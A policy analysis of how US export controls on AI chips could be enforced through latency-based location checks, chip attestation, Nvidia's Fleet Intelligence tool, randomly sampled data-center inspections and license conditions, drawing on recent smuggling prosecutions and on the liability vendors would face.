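Location checks appear in nearly every row, but the Chip Security Act might not have put them in place, because it does not direct Commerce to cover chips inside the United States. In the four reseller cases, the exporter was allegedly the smuggler, so the checks would have worked only if Nvidia had already built them into chips for American customers.

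The government's choice of threshold would have determined which orders were reported to BIS. CNAS proposed a threshold of 100 computers. The alleged order for Megaspeed through a Japanese company was about ten times that size, so BIS would have received a report, though the report would have named the Japanese company. EarthMade's order for 27 servers would have fallen below the threshold. A smuggler could buy $300 million of servers in about 40 orders of that size without triggering a report, unless BIS also added up each buyer's orders.

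Audits do worst, because the four resellers had no data center to visit and the replicas allegedly fooled the auditors in the Supermicro case. At least $510 million of servers had gone to China by mid-May 2025, and that audit did not take place until August. Daily location checks could have raised an alarm in May. The alarm would not have brought back the servers already in China, but it would have given Supermicro a reason to refuse the buyer's next order.

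## Whether a chip can show where it is

In most of the smuggling cases, location checks would have helped only if they worked against the chip owner's wishes. The checks rely on the speed of light, which no owner can change. The harder problems are confirming that the right chip responded and deciding what to do about chips that don't respond.

### The arithmetic of a location check

The usual method needs a secret key stored inside each chip and a "landmark" server, a trusted computer at a known location. A check has four steps:

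1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms, using a matching public key from the vendor, that this chip signed this number.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The maximum distance follows from a short formula:

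distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a message, the chip is within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server. The division by two accounts for the trip there and back. A cautious regulator could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives 1,500 km.

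For example, a chip might be meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, with the landmark server nearby in Singapore. The main island of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from the server. A reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore rule out that island and all of mainland China at either speed.

The formula gives an upper limit on the distance, and the chip is usually closer. Cables seldom run straight, routers hold data briefly, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. An owner could also deliberately delay the reply, but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow reply therefore does not show where the chip is, though a fast one shows that it is near the server. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason.

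Checking a chip's location by network delay suits export enforcement quite well. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen wants it to look close to Singapore, and added delay can only make it look farther away. But an honest owner with a slow network can also fail the check.

Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Singapore and Bangkok are about 1,420 km apart. If a chip answers servers in both cities within 8 milliseconds, it is within 800 km of each. That places it in a strip near the Thai-Malaysian border, about 730 km long and about 180 km across at its widest. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

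A chip's location is harder to verify in places close to China. Fuzhou is about 250 km across the strait from Taipei, so a server in Taipei can rule out Fuzhou only if the chip replies in less than 2.5 milliseconds. Ordinary network delays could take up much of that time. More servers help, but only if they are near the chip and connected to it by a fast network.

### What attestation adds

Timing alone cannot show which device replied. Any computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shenzhen, so the check also needs attestation, a signed statement from the chip about its identity and software.

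In Nvidia's version, as the company describes it, a program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, and the chip signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the values expected for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. This comparison matters because the location software would be part of the firmware, and a valid signature would be much weaker evidence of the chip's location if the owner could replace that software undetected.

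Attestation alone does not show where a chip is, but combined with timing it limits how far away the secret key can be, and that key should be inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. In small-scale tests, their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy. This is promising, but telling a million chips apart is much harder.

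*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* applies both a similar fingerprint and the distance limit to rented chips whose attestation features the tenant cannot use. Its guarantees are weaker, and it assumes that the host cooperates. It might help a cloud company prove where its chips are, but a smuggler could refuse to run the test.

### What tests and published designs have found

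*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that researchers have tried a rudimentary version of the delay check on Nvidia's H100. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that the company tracks the location of its in-house AI chips across its data centers. This shows that tracking works at scale, but not that it would catch a smuggler, since Google owns the buildings where the chips are kept and has no reason to misreport their locations.

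Estimates of accuracy vary:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | About 20 miles at best |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | About 50 miles |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Median of about 60 miles |
| Reuters, on Nvidia's software | Roughly as precise as ordinary internet geolocation |

The CSET figure comes from Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took it from another news report. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Foundation for American Innovation support the Chip Security Act. The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, which relays a December 2025 Reuters report.

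These figures conflict less than they seem to, since a best case should be better than a median. They all depend on having servers nearby, because 60 miles corresponds to only about one millisecond of round-trip time in fiber. The Foundation for American Innovation says its figure is enough to identify a chip's country with nearly perfect accuracy, which is believable for Malaysia but less so for a country that borders China. None of these figures is precise enough to tell two neighboring data centers apart. A check could therefore support a claim that a chip is outside China, which is what the Chip Security Act calls for, but not a claim that it is in the building named on a license.

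Researchers also disagree about how soon the method could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly effective and estimate that it would take about a year to introduce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it highly feasible but estimates two to four years. Part of the disagreement may come from how much tampering a chip has to withstand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts software-based checks in the near term but says that strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research. An early version could therefore be useful against ordinary resellers well before it could be trusted against a foreign intelligence service.

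CSET compared the delay check with physical inspections, video inspections, mailing in chips, and inventory software. It also looked at other ways of locating a chip, such as satellite signals. It asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only the delay check and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the delay check in any of them. However, a simulation cannot show how many smuggled chips will actually respond to the check. Feldgoise said that the delay check has "serious limitations".

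### What the check would miss

A chip can respond to a location check only once it is installed, powered up and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method offers little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly kept servers in a warehouse, which would have given it an excuse for their not responding. Regulators would need to set a deadline for each chip's first response, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and treat a missed deadline as a reason to ask questions.

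Even after installation, a chip may stop responding for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. If a million exported chips failed at that rate, about 4,500 would stop responding each year, or 12 a day. Repair records could explain most of these, so the number seems manageable. Network faults and disconnected data centers would probably cause many more false alarms.

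A determined adversary may also be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted location, for example by compromising the chip's key or a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering each chip at a specific location and placing more servers near countries where diversion is likely. These measures would make cheating harder but not impossible.

The biggest gap in a location check is that it doesn't show who is using the chip, even when the location is accurate. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that a location means little without context. A server in Singapore passes the check even if a Chinese company is renting it illegally. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent over twice as much computing power abroad as smugglers have supplied, and a location check would flag none of the rented chips. The Tech Policy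 Press article also argues that tracking is not feasible at scale because chips are buried inside servers and complicated infrastructure. That objection is weaker, because the chip itself responds to the check and nobody has to find it in the rack.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could do part of this job, though it first presented the tool as a way to manage data centers. In December 2025 Nvidia described an optional service that customers can install to monitor large numbers of its chips. The service became generally available in 2026, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it is free. By December 3, 2026, Huang was telling senators that Nvidia had developed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

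Fleet Intelligence runs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory, network links, faults and software settings, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers see the results on a dashboard. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends. The company says the agent only reads data and cannot change how a chip works.

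Nvidia's May 2026 technical description gives much less detail about location. It describes a dashboard that groups machines into "compute zones", which are sets of machines the customer has enrolled at the same site. A zone could be little more than a label chosen by the customer. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that the software also estimates location from the communication delay between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers. If BIS is going to rely on the tool in audits, it should ask Nvidia to publish how that estimate works and how often it is wrong.

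Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It does not support the A100, so it could not have tracked the 400 A100s that the Florida defendants allegedly exported. It offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so an H200 can report its temperature through the tool but cannot use it to prove its identity. Hopper's hardware may not be the obstacle, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the H100 already has secure features that could support location checks. Extending attestation to Hopper would make the tool much more useful, since many of the smuggled chips in the court cases were H100s and H200s.

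Nvidia plans to make the tool, so far optional, a requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud providers there would have to join a monitoring program to become official partners. But Nvidia's November 30 announcement gave no start date, list of covered chips or penalty for refusing, as Voltgrid News noted. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would get the data outside an audit.

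Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which makes it harder to call monitoring untested. But that is less than 2% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The covered chips presumably belong to customers who wanted the service, so their experience is weak evidence of how often unwilling owners would turn it off.

A legal requirement for location checks could be less intrusive than Fleet Intelligence. Confirming a chip's location requires timing a signed reply from it, so the regulator does not need data on the chip's workload. That data could reveal when a company is training a new model, which many customers would rather not share with their supplier.

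### Software that prevents large clusters

The draft rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 would have based a license exemption partly on software that keeps chips from joining a larger cluster, but the reported terms did not specify how the software would work.

Such software would have to control which chips can exchange data. Each chip could store a signed list of permitted chips and block connections to any others. Alternatively, chips could connect to any other chip, but only slowly outside their own group. A large training run needs chips to share results constantly, while a service that answers users' questions can often run on a few servers that exchange little data with one another. A speed limit could therefore block large training runs without affecting most ordinary business uses.

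The limit would have to be strict, since DeepSeek managed to train its V3 model on H800s despite their slower links.

The restriction would have to cover both Nvidia's own links, which connect chips in the same rack, and the network equipment between racks, which may come from other companies. It would also have to be part of the chip's firmware, because a buyer could easily delete an ordinary program, and attestation would have to reveal any change to the firmware. At the replacement rate in the supercomputer study, the operator of 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year, and someone would have to approve each new chip for the group.

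Some researchers propose stronger hardware for this kind of rule. In a design called FlexHEG, a separate security processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure would enforce limits on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to such a processor would probably take less than a year. But the processor would have to exist first, and it would not help with chips already sold. Cluster limits seem much further from practical use than location checks, so basing a license exemption on them now would be risky.

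### Reporting, licensing and shutdown

People arguing over "backdoors" often conflate reporting a chip's location with refusing to run without a license and accepting a command to shut down. A vendor could build location reporting without either of the other two features. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* similarly distinguishes methods that show where a chip is from those that restrict where it can be used.

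Location reporting gives nobody control over the chip, but it still carries some risk, because any software that handles outside messages may contain a flaw that lets an intruder in. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* objects that the Chip Security Act would build an "attack surface", meaning more places where an intruder can try to break in. Making the feature mandatory would worsen this risk in one respect, because the same flaw could exist in millions of chips whose owners are not allowed to remove the feature. A breach could also reveal where thousands of data centers are.

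Careful design can reduce these risks. The location software needs only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip, and the owner could start each check so that the chip never has to accept unexpected messages. Vendors could publish the code, as Nvidia has done with its agent. That agent is good evidence that the risks can be reduced, since the company says it "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations". Owners already depend on Nvidia's firmware, so a location check would mostly add to an existing risk rather than create a new one. The remaining risk seems acceptable if outside experts can test the system before Commerce requires it.

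Representative Bill Foster wants Congress to go further and require that chips have a license to run. The chip would check for a signed, unexpired license and stop or slow down if it found none. Unlike a location check, this would work on a chip that never connects to a network, because the chip would stop when its license ran out. The chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

The main danger is that a mistake or an outage could shut down lawful chips. The length of the license determines how serious this would be. If licenses lasted 90 days, with expiry dates spread evenly, a one-day failure of the licensing system would affect about 1% of chips, and owners who renewed a week early would notice nothing. But a smuggled chip could keep running for up to 90 days. Shorter licenses would stop smuggled chips sooner but leave lawful owners more exposed to failures of the licensing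 system.

Supporters can point out that restrictions of this kind are already common. CNAS noted in 2024 that Apple's iPhone uses hardware to block unauthorized apps. This shows the technology can work on a large scale, but an iPhone keeps working when it rejects an app, while an AI chip would stop working without a license. Good engineering also cannot prevent a government from deliberately refusing to renew licenses. If the US government fell out with Saudi Arabia, it could refuse to renew every license there, and a data center in Riyadh would have at most 90 days before its chips stopped, so for that customer a license would differ from a kill switch mostly in giving some notice.

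Remote shutdown is the most dangerous of the three. A chip would shut down when it received a signed command, so anyone who stole the signing key could disable large numbers of chips almost at once, including those in hospitals and banks. Requiring several people to approve each command, or limiting how many chips one command could affect, would reduce the danger. But the feature would do little against smugglers, because a chip cut off from outside networks never receives the command. Honest customers, who keep their chips connected, would bear most of the risk. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is most convincing here. The case for requiring location checks does not depend on adding a shutdown command.

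## Whether large installations can be inspected

Location checks leave some work for on-site inspectors. Some chips won't respond, and some that do may be used by a customer who should not have them. An inspector who visits the data center can do much to account for the unresponsive chips, but only a little to detect unauthorized customers.

### From the inventory to the report

Avellar and Grunewald set out an inspection procedure that they think could be ready in about a year. Before the visit, the operator sends in its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving records, and names the staff who will meet the inspectors. Naming the staff is a sensible precaution, because a contractor in the Supermicro case allegedly answered inspectors' questions while posing as a law firm's assistant.

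Inspectors also need their own record of what should be on site. BIS has figures from license applications and export filings, but these are totals of past shipments and don't show what is there now. The EAR's general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs either. If inspectors have only the operator's list, they won't notice that a server is missing if the operator left it off the list.

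At the site, the inspectors confirm who they are dealing with and choose servers at random, ideally in two ways. They pick serial numbers from the list and ask to see those machines, which will reveal missing servers. They also pick racks and check the contents against the list, which will reveal servers the operator did not declare.

A matching serial number is weak evidence because the sticker is easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald recommend looking for signs of tampering and testing whether the machine works. A stronger but slower test is attestation, in which the chip answers a cryptographic challenge that a dummy cannot. A dishonest operator might forward the challenge to a real chip in China, so the inspector should connect directly to the server and time the reply. Attestation would also reveal whether someone had removed the chips and left the case behind.

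The building's electricity use provides another check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing it with what the declared chips should draw, mainly to find undeclared ones. The same comparison can reveal missing chips if many are gone. Two thousand servers with eight H100s each need roughly 23 megawatts when busy, so a half-empty site would stand out. If 5% of the servers were missing, the total would fall by only about one megawatt, which ordinary changes in workload could hide.

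The inspectors would then check compliance with the November 2026 rule on remote access by comparing tenants' rental contracts and bills with the site's capacity. Avellar and Grunewald call such audits novel and rate them as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

Inspectors who find a server in its rack still can't tell from that who used it last month. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that chips keep activity logs for inspectors to analyze. Without such logs, inspectors depend on records that the operator could edit. Even a perfect log would identify only the account that used the chip, and that account might belong to a shell company.

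Finally, the inspectors file a report with BIS that includes photographs marked with the time and place, the serial numbers they checked, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations. Some discrepancies will be innocent. At the replacement rate in the supercomputer study, about 0.45% a year, an inspector who checks 59 eight-chip servers should expect staff to have replaced about two of the chips in the past year. The operator should have repair records for those replacements. An unexplained discrepancy would justify a second visit or a delay in the operator's next license.

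### How many servers to check

Inspectors don't have to check every server. If they choose at random, a simple formula gives the approximate chance of finding at least one gap:

chance = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

Suppose a site should have 2,000 servers and 5% of them are missing. If an inspector looks for 59 servers chosen at random, each has a 95% chance of being there, so the chance of finding all 59 is about 5% (0.95⁵⁹). Checking 3% of the servers therefore gives the inspector about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. At ten minutes a server, this would take one team about ten hours.

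The method is much weaker against small thefts:

| Servers missing out of 2,000 | Servers checked | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 59 | about 95% |
| 20 (1%) | 59 | about 45% |
| 20 (1%) | 280 | about 95% |

Twenty servers hold 160 chips and would cost about $5.6 million at the price EarthMade allegedly paid, so an operator could steal a useful number and still have a better than even chance of passing one inspection. But four inspections, each with a new random sample, would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one missing server if the same 20 stayed missing.

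These figures hold only if the inspector recognizes every gap in the sample, and dummy machines can hide gaps. If dummies fill all 100 gaps and the inspector recognizes half of those in the sample, the chance of catching the operator falls from 95% to about 78%. If the inspector recognizes one in ten, it falls to about 26%. Checking more stickers doesn't help if the inspector cannot tell a dummy from a real server, so a small sample with attestation is more useful than a large one without it.

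Inspectors should also keep the sample secret until they arrive. If an operator is missing 100 servers but knows in advance which 59 the inspector will ask to see, it needs to fake only about three.

### Notice and "periodic" audits

The Supermicro case suggests what an operator can do with even a day's notice. According to EconoTimes, the indictment describes a recording from December 18, 2025, in which the contractor and others swapped serial-number stickers the day before a Commerce Department inspection. They evidently knew the inspection date in advance.

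An operator with several sites may be able to borrow real servers from a sister site instead of using dummies. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a few trucks could bring in 100 servers overnight. Inspecting both sites on the same day would prevent this.

This is why Rehman objects to the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act and wants visits to be random or at very short notice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also recommends short notice, random timing and random sampling.

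Supporters of the act have two good replies. "Periodic" doesn't have to mean regular, as Rehman concedes, so Commerce could require one visit a quarter on a date the operator doesn't know. The June 2026 text also lets Commerce combine audits with location checks, which would show whether servers were in place only during audit week. But the text requires neither, and operators will lobby for scheduled visits, which are easier to staff. The criticism of the wording is correct, but Commerce could fix the problem in its rule without returning to Congress.

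Surprise inspections are harder to arrange abroad, where US officials may need to notify the host government. Data centers also check visitors' identities before letting them in. A day's notice to the operator may be the practical minimum, which is tolerable if inspectors wait until they arrive to choose which servers to check and use attestation.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe ways to carry out surprise checks remotely. In a video walkthrough, the auditor tells staff which racks to open and has them hold up a code to prove the video is live. This is much cheaper than a visit, but AI-generated video could fool the auditor.

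BIS could instead name a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest US embassy or consulate. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would be hard to get to the embassy in Kuala Lumpur in time. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognize chips with swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption for owners, since data centers already swap out faulty chips. This argument is more convincing for older servers than for the newest Blackwell racks, where several processors share a board.

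### Three possible inspectors

The inspectors could be US officials, the vendor's staff or an independent auditor.

| | US officials | Vendor | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good if the host government consents | Good where a contract allows it; weak after resale | Good if a license or contract requires it |
| Skill | Strong on fraud, weaker on hardware | Strong on hardware | Has to be built up and tested |
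| Independence | Independent of the seller, but answer to political appointees | Poor | Depends on who chooses and pays |
| Number of sites | Few | Many, if the vendor pays | Many, once there are enough auditors |

US officials cannot enter a building in another country on their own authority, so inspections depend on the host government's consent. End-use checks can find missing servers only if they take place after the chips ship, because before then there is nothing to count. Commerce's Office of Inspector General, or OIG (2026), calls these checks post-shipment verifications.

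The joint visit to Megaspeed in June 2025, the best-known check of an AI chip buyer, shows that a friendly government can get American agents access to a buyer's premises. But the statement about the visit from the U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice does not include a count of the chips.

Singapore can also help only within its own borders. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), Singapore's police and customs had been investigating Megaspeed and other companies since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had gone further. Counting them in Malaysia would also have required the Malaysian government's consent.

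A vendor can get around some of these obstacles by writing a right to inspect into its sales contracts. Each server maker and distributor would have to include the same term in its contract with the next buyer. Nvidia knows its hardware better than any outside inspector, and it plans more checks. Its November 2026 compliance program includes on-site visits after shipment, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026).

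Nvidia's earlier visits to Megaspeed's sites weaken the case for vendor audits. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said it had confirmed through these visits that the chips its partners had shipped were "where they are supposed to be", according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. But inventory details that US officials received showed that Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips in data centers. More than half of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwell chips, so tens of thousands were probably elsewhere. Nvidia said it had also checked warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the rest.

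Later reporting raised more doubts. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia declined to comment on this. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of its partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. None of this proves that chips went to China, but an auditor whose list omits 50,000 chips could find every chip on it and still miss a large diversion.

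Independent auditors have little track record in this field. BIS has no system for accrediting them, though Avellar and Grunewald think such a system could expand enforcement without many more government staff. In the Supermicro case, a defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count can find small shortfalls that a sample would miss, but because Megaspeed chose the firm, critics are unlikely to accept a finding that no chips are missing unless they can check it.

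The most sensible arrangement is probably for accredited auditors to do the routine counting and for BIS to choose the auditor for each site. BIS officers could then concentrate on suspicious sites and repeat some of the auditors' work. The vendor would supply serial numbers and the attestation tools but would not decide whether its customer had passed.

### Access terms in the Gulf deals

The best time to negotiate inspection access is before the chips ship, when the buyer has the most to lose by refusing. Washington had that opportunity with the Gulf chip deals. In November 2025, Commerce authorized G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

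That phrase doesn't specify who may enter the buildings or whether anyone has to count the chips. Counting them would not be hard. 35,000 GB300s fill fewer than 500 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and an inspector could walk past every rack in a day.

BIS had already written more specific terms for its special authorization for data centers. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that under the program, created that year, officials were to consider whether an applicant agreed to on-site checks by US officials and whether the applicant's government had given assurances about how it would use the technology. The program's guidelines, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, also called for a credible plan for meeting "physical, cyber, and personnel security standards" or a track record of doing so. Avellar and Grunewald add that approved operators had to keep inventory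 logs and report twice a year, which would have given inspectors a baseline they otherwise lack.

Although the authorization is gone, BIS can still put the same terms into individual licenses. Inspection rights, inventory logs and twice-yearly reports would be reasonable conditions for any buyer of 35,000 advanced chips.

### What changes with size

Large sites are easier to find and monitor than small ones. A data center with 200,000 GB300s, the top tier in Commerce's withdrawn draft, draws about 400 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or a power company. There are few such sites, so even a small team of inspectors could visit each one several times a year.

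Sampling is also more efficient at a large site, at least for detecting the theft of a large share of its servers. If 5% of the servers are missing, checking 59 gives about a 95% chance of detecting the loss, whether the site should have 2,000 servers or 25,000. But 100 missing servers are only 0.4% of the larger site, and 59 checks would detect that loss about 21% of the time.

Inspecting only large, declared sites would also miss resellers like those in four of the six court cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency made a similar mistake with nuclear inspections. Its focus on particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before the early 1990s, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The agency later drew on a wider range of information about each country.

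A large site is much harder to inspect for illegal renting. If tenants rented an average of 500 chips each, a 200,000-chip site would have 400 tenants, and some of them might sublet. About 330 Blackwell chips, less than 0.2% of the site, are enough to cross the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Those chips would be in their racks with the right serial numbers, so only the review of tenants could find the illegal renting.

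Random sampling is little help here. If one of 400 tenants were secretly Chinese-owned, an inspector who investigated 59 of them at random would have only a 15% chance of including it. Inspectors would do better to start with new tenants that rent a lot of computing power and have owners who are hard to identify, and to trace the payments. This work suits an accountant more than an engineer, and much of it can be done without visiting the data center.

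## What the law allows and what liability vendors would take on

BIS could probably require companies to track exported chips under existing law, at least when a sale needs a license. Liability is the harder problem, because a vendor that tracks its chips may learn things that make its next repair or sale illegal, and current law gives it little protection in return for tracking them.

### Whether BIS needs a new statute

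Section 1754 of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require licenses and compliance measures, put conditions on American and foreign parties, and collect the information it needs. The section does not require these conditions to end when the goods arrive. Under the EAR, BIS can revise or revoke a license without notice, and the license holder generally remains responsible for meeting its terms.

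BIS already uses licenses to regulate what happens after a sale. Morgan Lewis notes that the January 2026 conditions on H200 sales do this. BIS went much further with ZTE, a Chinese telecom company that had violated US export controls. In a 2018 settlement, ZTE agreed to keep a compliance team chosen by BIS in place for ten years. ZTE agreed because it could not survive without American parts, so the case is better evidence of BIS's leverage than of its legal authority.

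A license condition binds the license holder, which is often a server maker. If Dell holds the license for a data center in Kuala Lumpur, BIS can require Dell to report on the servers every month. BIS cannot use Dell's license to order Nvidia to write location software. But it could refuse the license unless the chips have that software, which would give Nvidia a strong reason to write it.

Many sales need no license, such as most sales to a Japanese-owned cloud company in Japan. To cover those sales, BIS would have to require a license for them and then exempt chips that can report their location. The draft that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 took roughly this approach to small installations. BIS could do this without Congress, but it would be bringing back the worldwide licensing that it abolished in November.

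Courts have become less willing to let agencies read old statutes broadly. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) it held that an emergency powers act did not authorize tariffs. But the 2018 act is much more explicit about licenses and compliance than the emergency act was about tariffs. It also exempts BIS from most of the procedures that companies use to challenge regulations. When a Chinese textile maker challenged its placement on the Entity List in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had to show a clear violation of the statute and could not do so.

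BIS would therefore probably win a case over license conditions that require monitoring. Its case would be weaker if it ordered Nvidia to update chips that customers had bought years earlier without needing a license, because there would be no new export to regulate.

The Chip Security Act would settle much of this by requiring BIS to use a power that is now optional. Huizenga's June 2026 text would apply even to chip designers that never held a license.

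### How monitoring creates knowledge

A company that ships chips directly to a Chinese-owned buyer can break the law without knowing it. The license requirement for such buyers applies worldwide and carries strict liability, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, so BIS does not have to show that the exporter knew who owned the buyer. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* therefore advises sellers to identify a buyer's parent company and headquarters before shipping.

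Nvidia is usually a step or two removed from that sale. Its main exposure is to General Prohibition Ten, the EAR's ban on selling or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowing in general that chips move from place to place does not meet that standard. Nvidia concedes in its latest annual report that "the end customer and shipping location may be different", as Caro notes, but that sentence does not connect any particular chip to a violation. A location check can, because it records a serial number, a time and a rough location.

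A company may also have knowledge that no single employee has. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court held that a corporation knows the sum of what its employees know. By that reasoning, if an engineer in California sees a customer's failed location check while a sales manager in Singapore accepts a new order from that customer, Nvidia knows both facts. Other courts have been wary of using this theory to prove criminal intent, but a cautious lawyer would plan for the possibility that a court applies it.

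Within limits, a vendor faces less legal risk if it chooses not to look for violations. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed from criminal law, the Supreme Court said willful blindness requires believing that something is highly likely to be true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A vendor that turned off alerts for one suspicious customer would meet that test, but one that never built an alert system probably would not.

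Company law, by contrast, gives Nvidia's directors a slight incentive to monitor for export violations. Nvidia is a Delaware corporation, so under the *Caremark* line of cases its shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to watch for serious violations of the law, or who ignore warnings. These suits seldom succeed. An ordinary compliance department would probably satisfy the duty, even if it never checked a chip's location.

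### Five hundred chips in the wrong country

Suppose Nvidia sells 500 H200s to a server maker, which exports them under a BIS license to a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Johor. A few months later, all 500 respond to a landmark server in Bangkok within one millisecond. They are therefore within about 100 km of the city and almost certainly in Thailand.

Nvidia therefore has strong evidence that the chips moved, but it does not yet know whether the move was illegal. The cloud company may have a license to send them to Thailand, and Nvidia cannot look this up because BIS keeps licensing records confidential. Nvidia should ask the server maker and the cloud company for the license, set a short deadline and keep a record of the answers. If the cloud company produces a valid license, Nvidia can close the inquiry. If it refuses to explain, Nvidia will find it hard to deny being aware of a high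 probability of a violation.

At that point it has three decisions to make:

- **Support:** Nvidia must stop servicing the 500 chips. That covers repairs and spare parts, and probably firmware updates too. Even taking back a broken chip under warranty could be a problem, because the ban extends to storing and transporting the item. Since September 2024, BIS has let anyone who reports a violation ask for permission to do these things, whether or not they committed it. Nvidia would be wise to ask whether it may keep running location checks on the chips, since BIS will want the results.
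- **Later sales:** Nvidia can keep supplying other customers. A new order for the same cloud company is different, because the missing explanation is a red flag. Nvidia should refuse the order until it gets an answer, or take the question to BIS. It can go on selling to the server maker, but telling the server maker what happened gives that company knowledge as well.
- **Disclosure:** The EAR do not generally require a company to report somebody else's violation. They do treat statements to BIS as continuing, so a license applicant must correct them promptly when an important fact changes. The server maker made the statements here, so this duty falls on it once it learns of the move. If Nvidia had applied for the license, the duty would be Nvidia's. A voluntary report can still help Nvidia, because BIS gives credit in later penalty cases to companies whose tips about others lead to enforcement.

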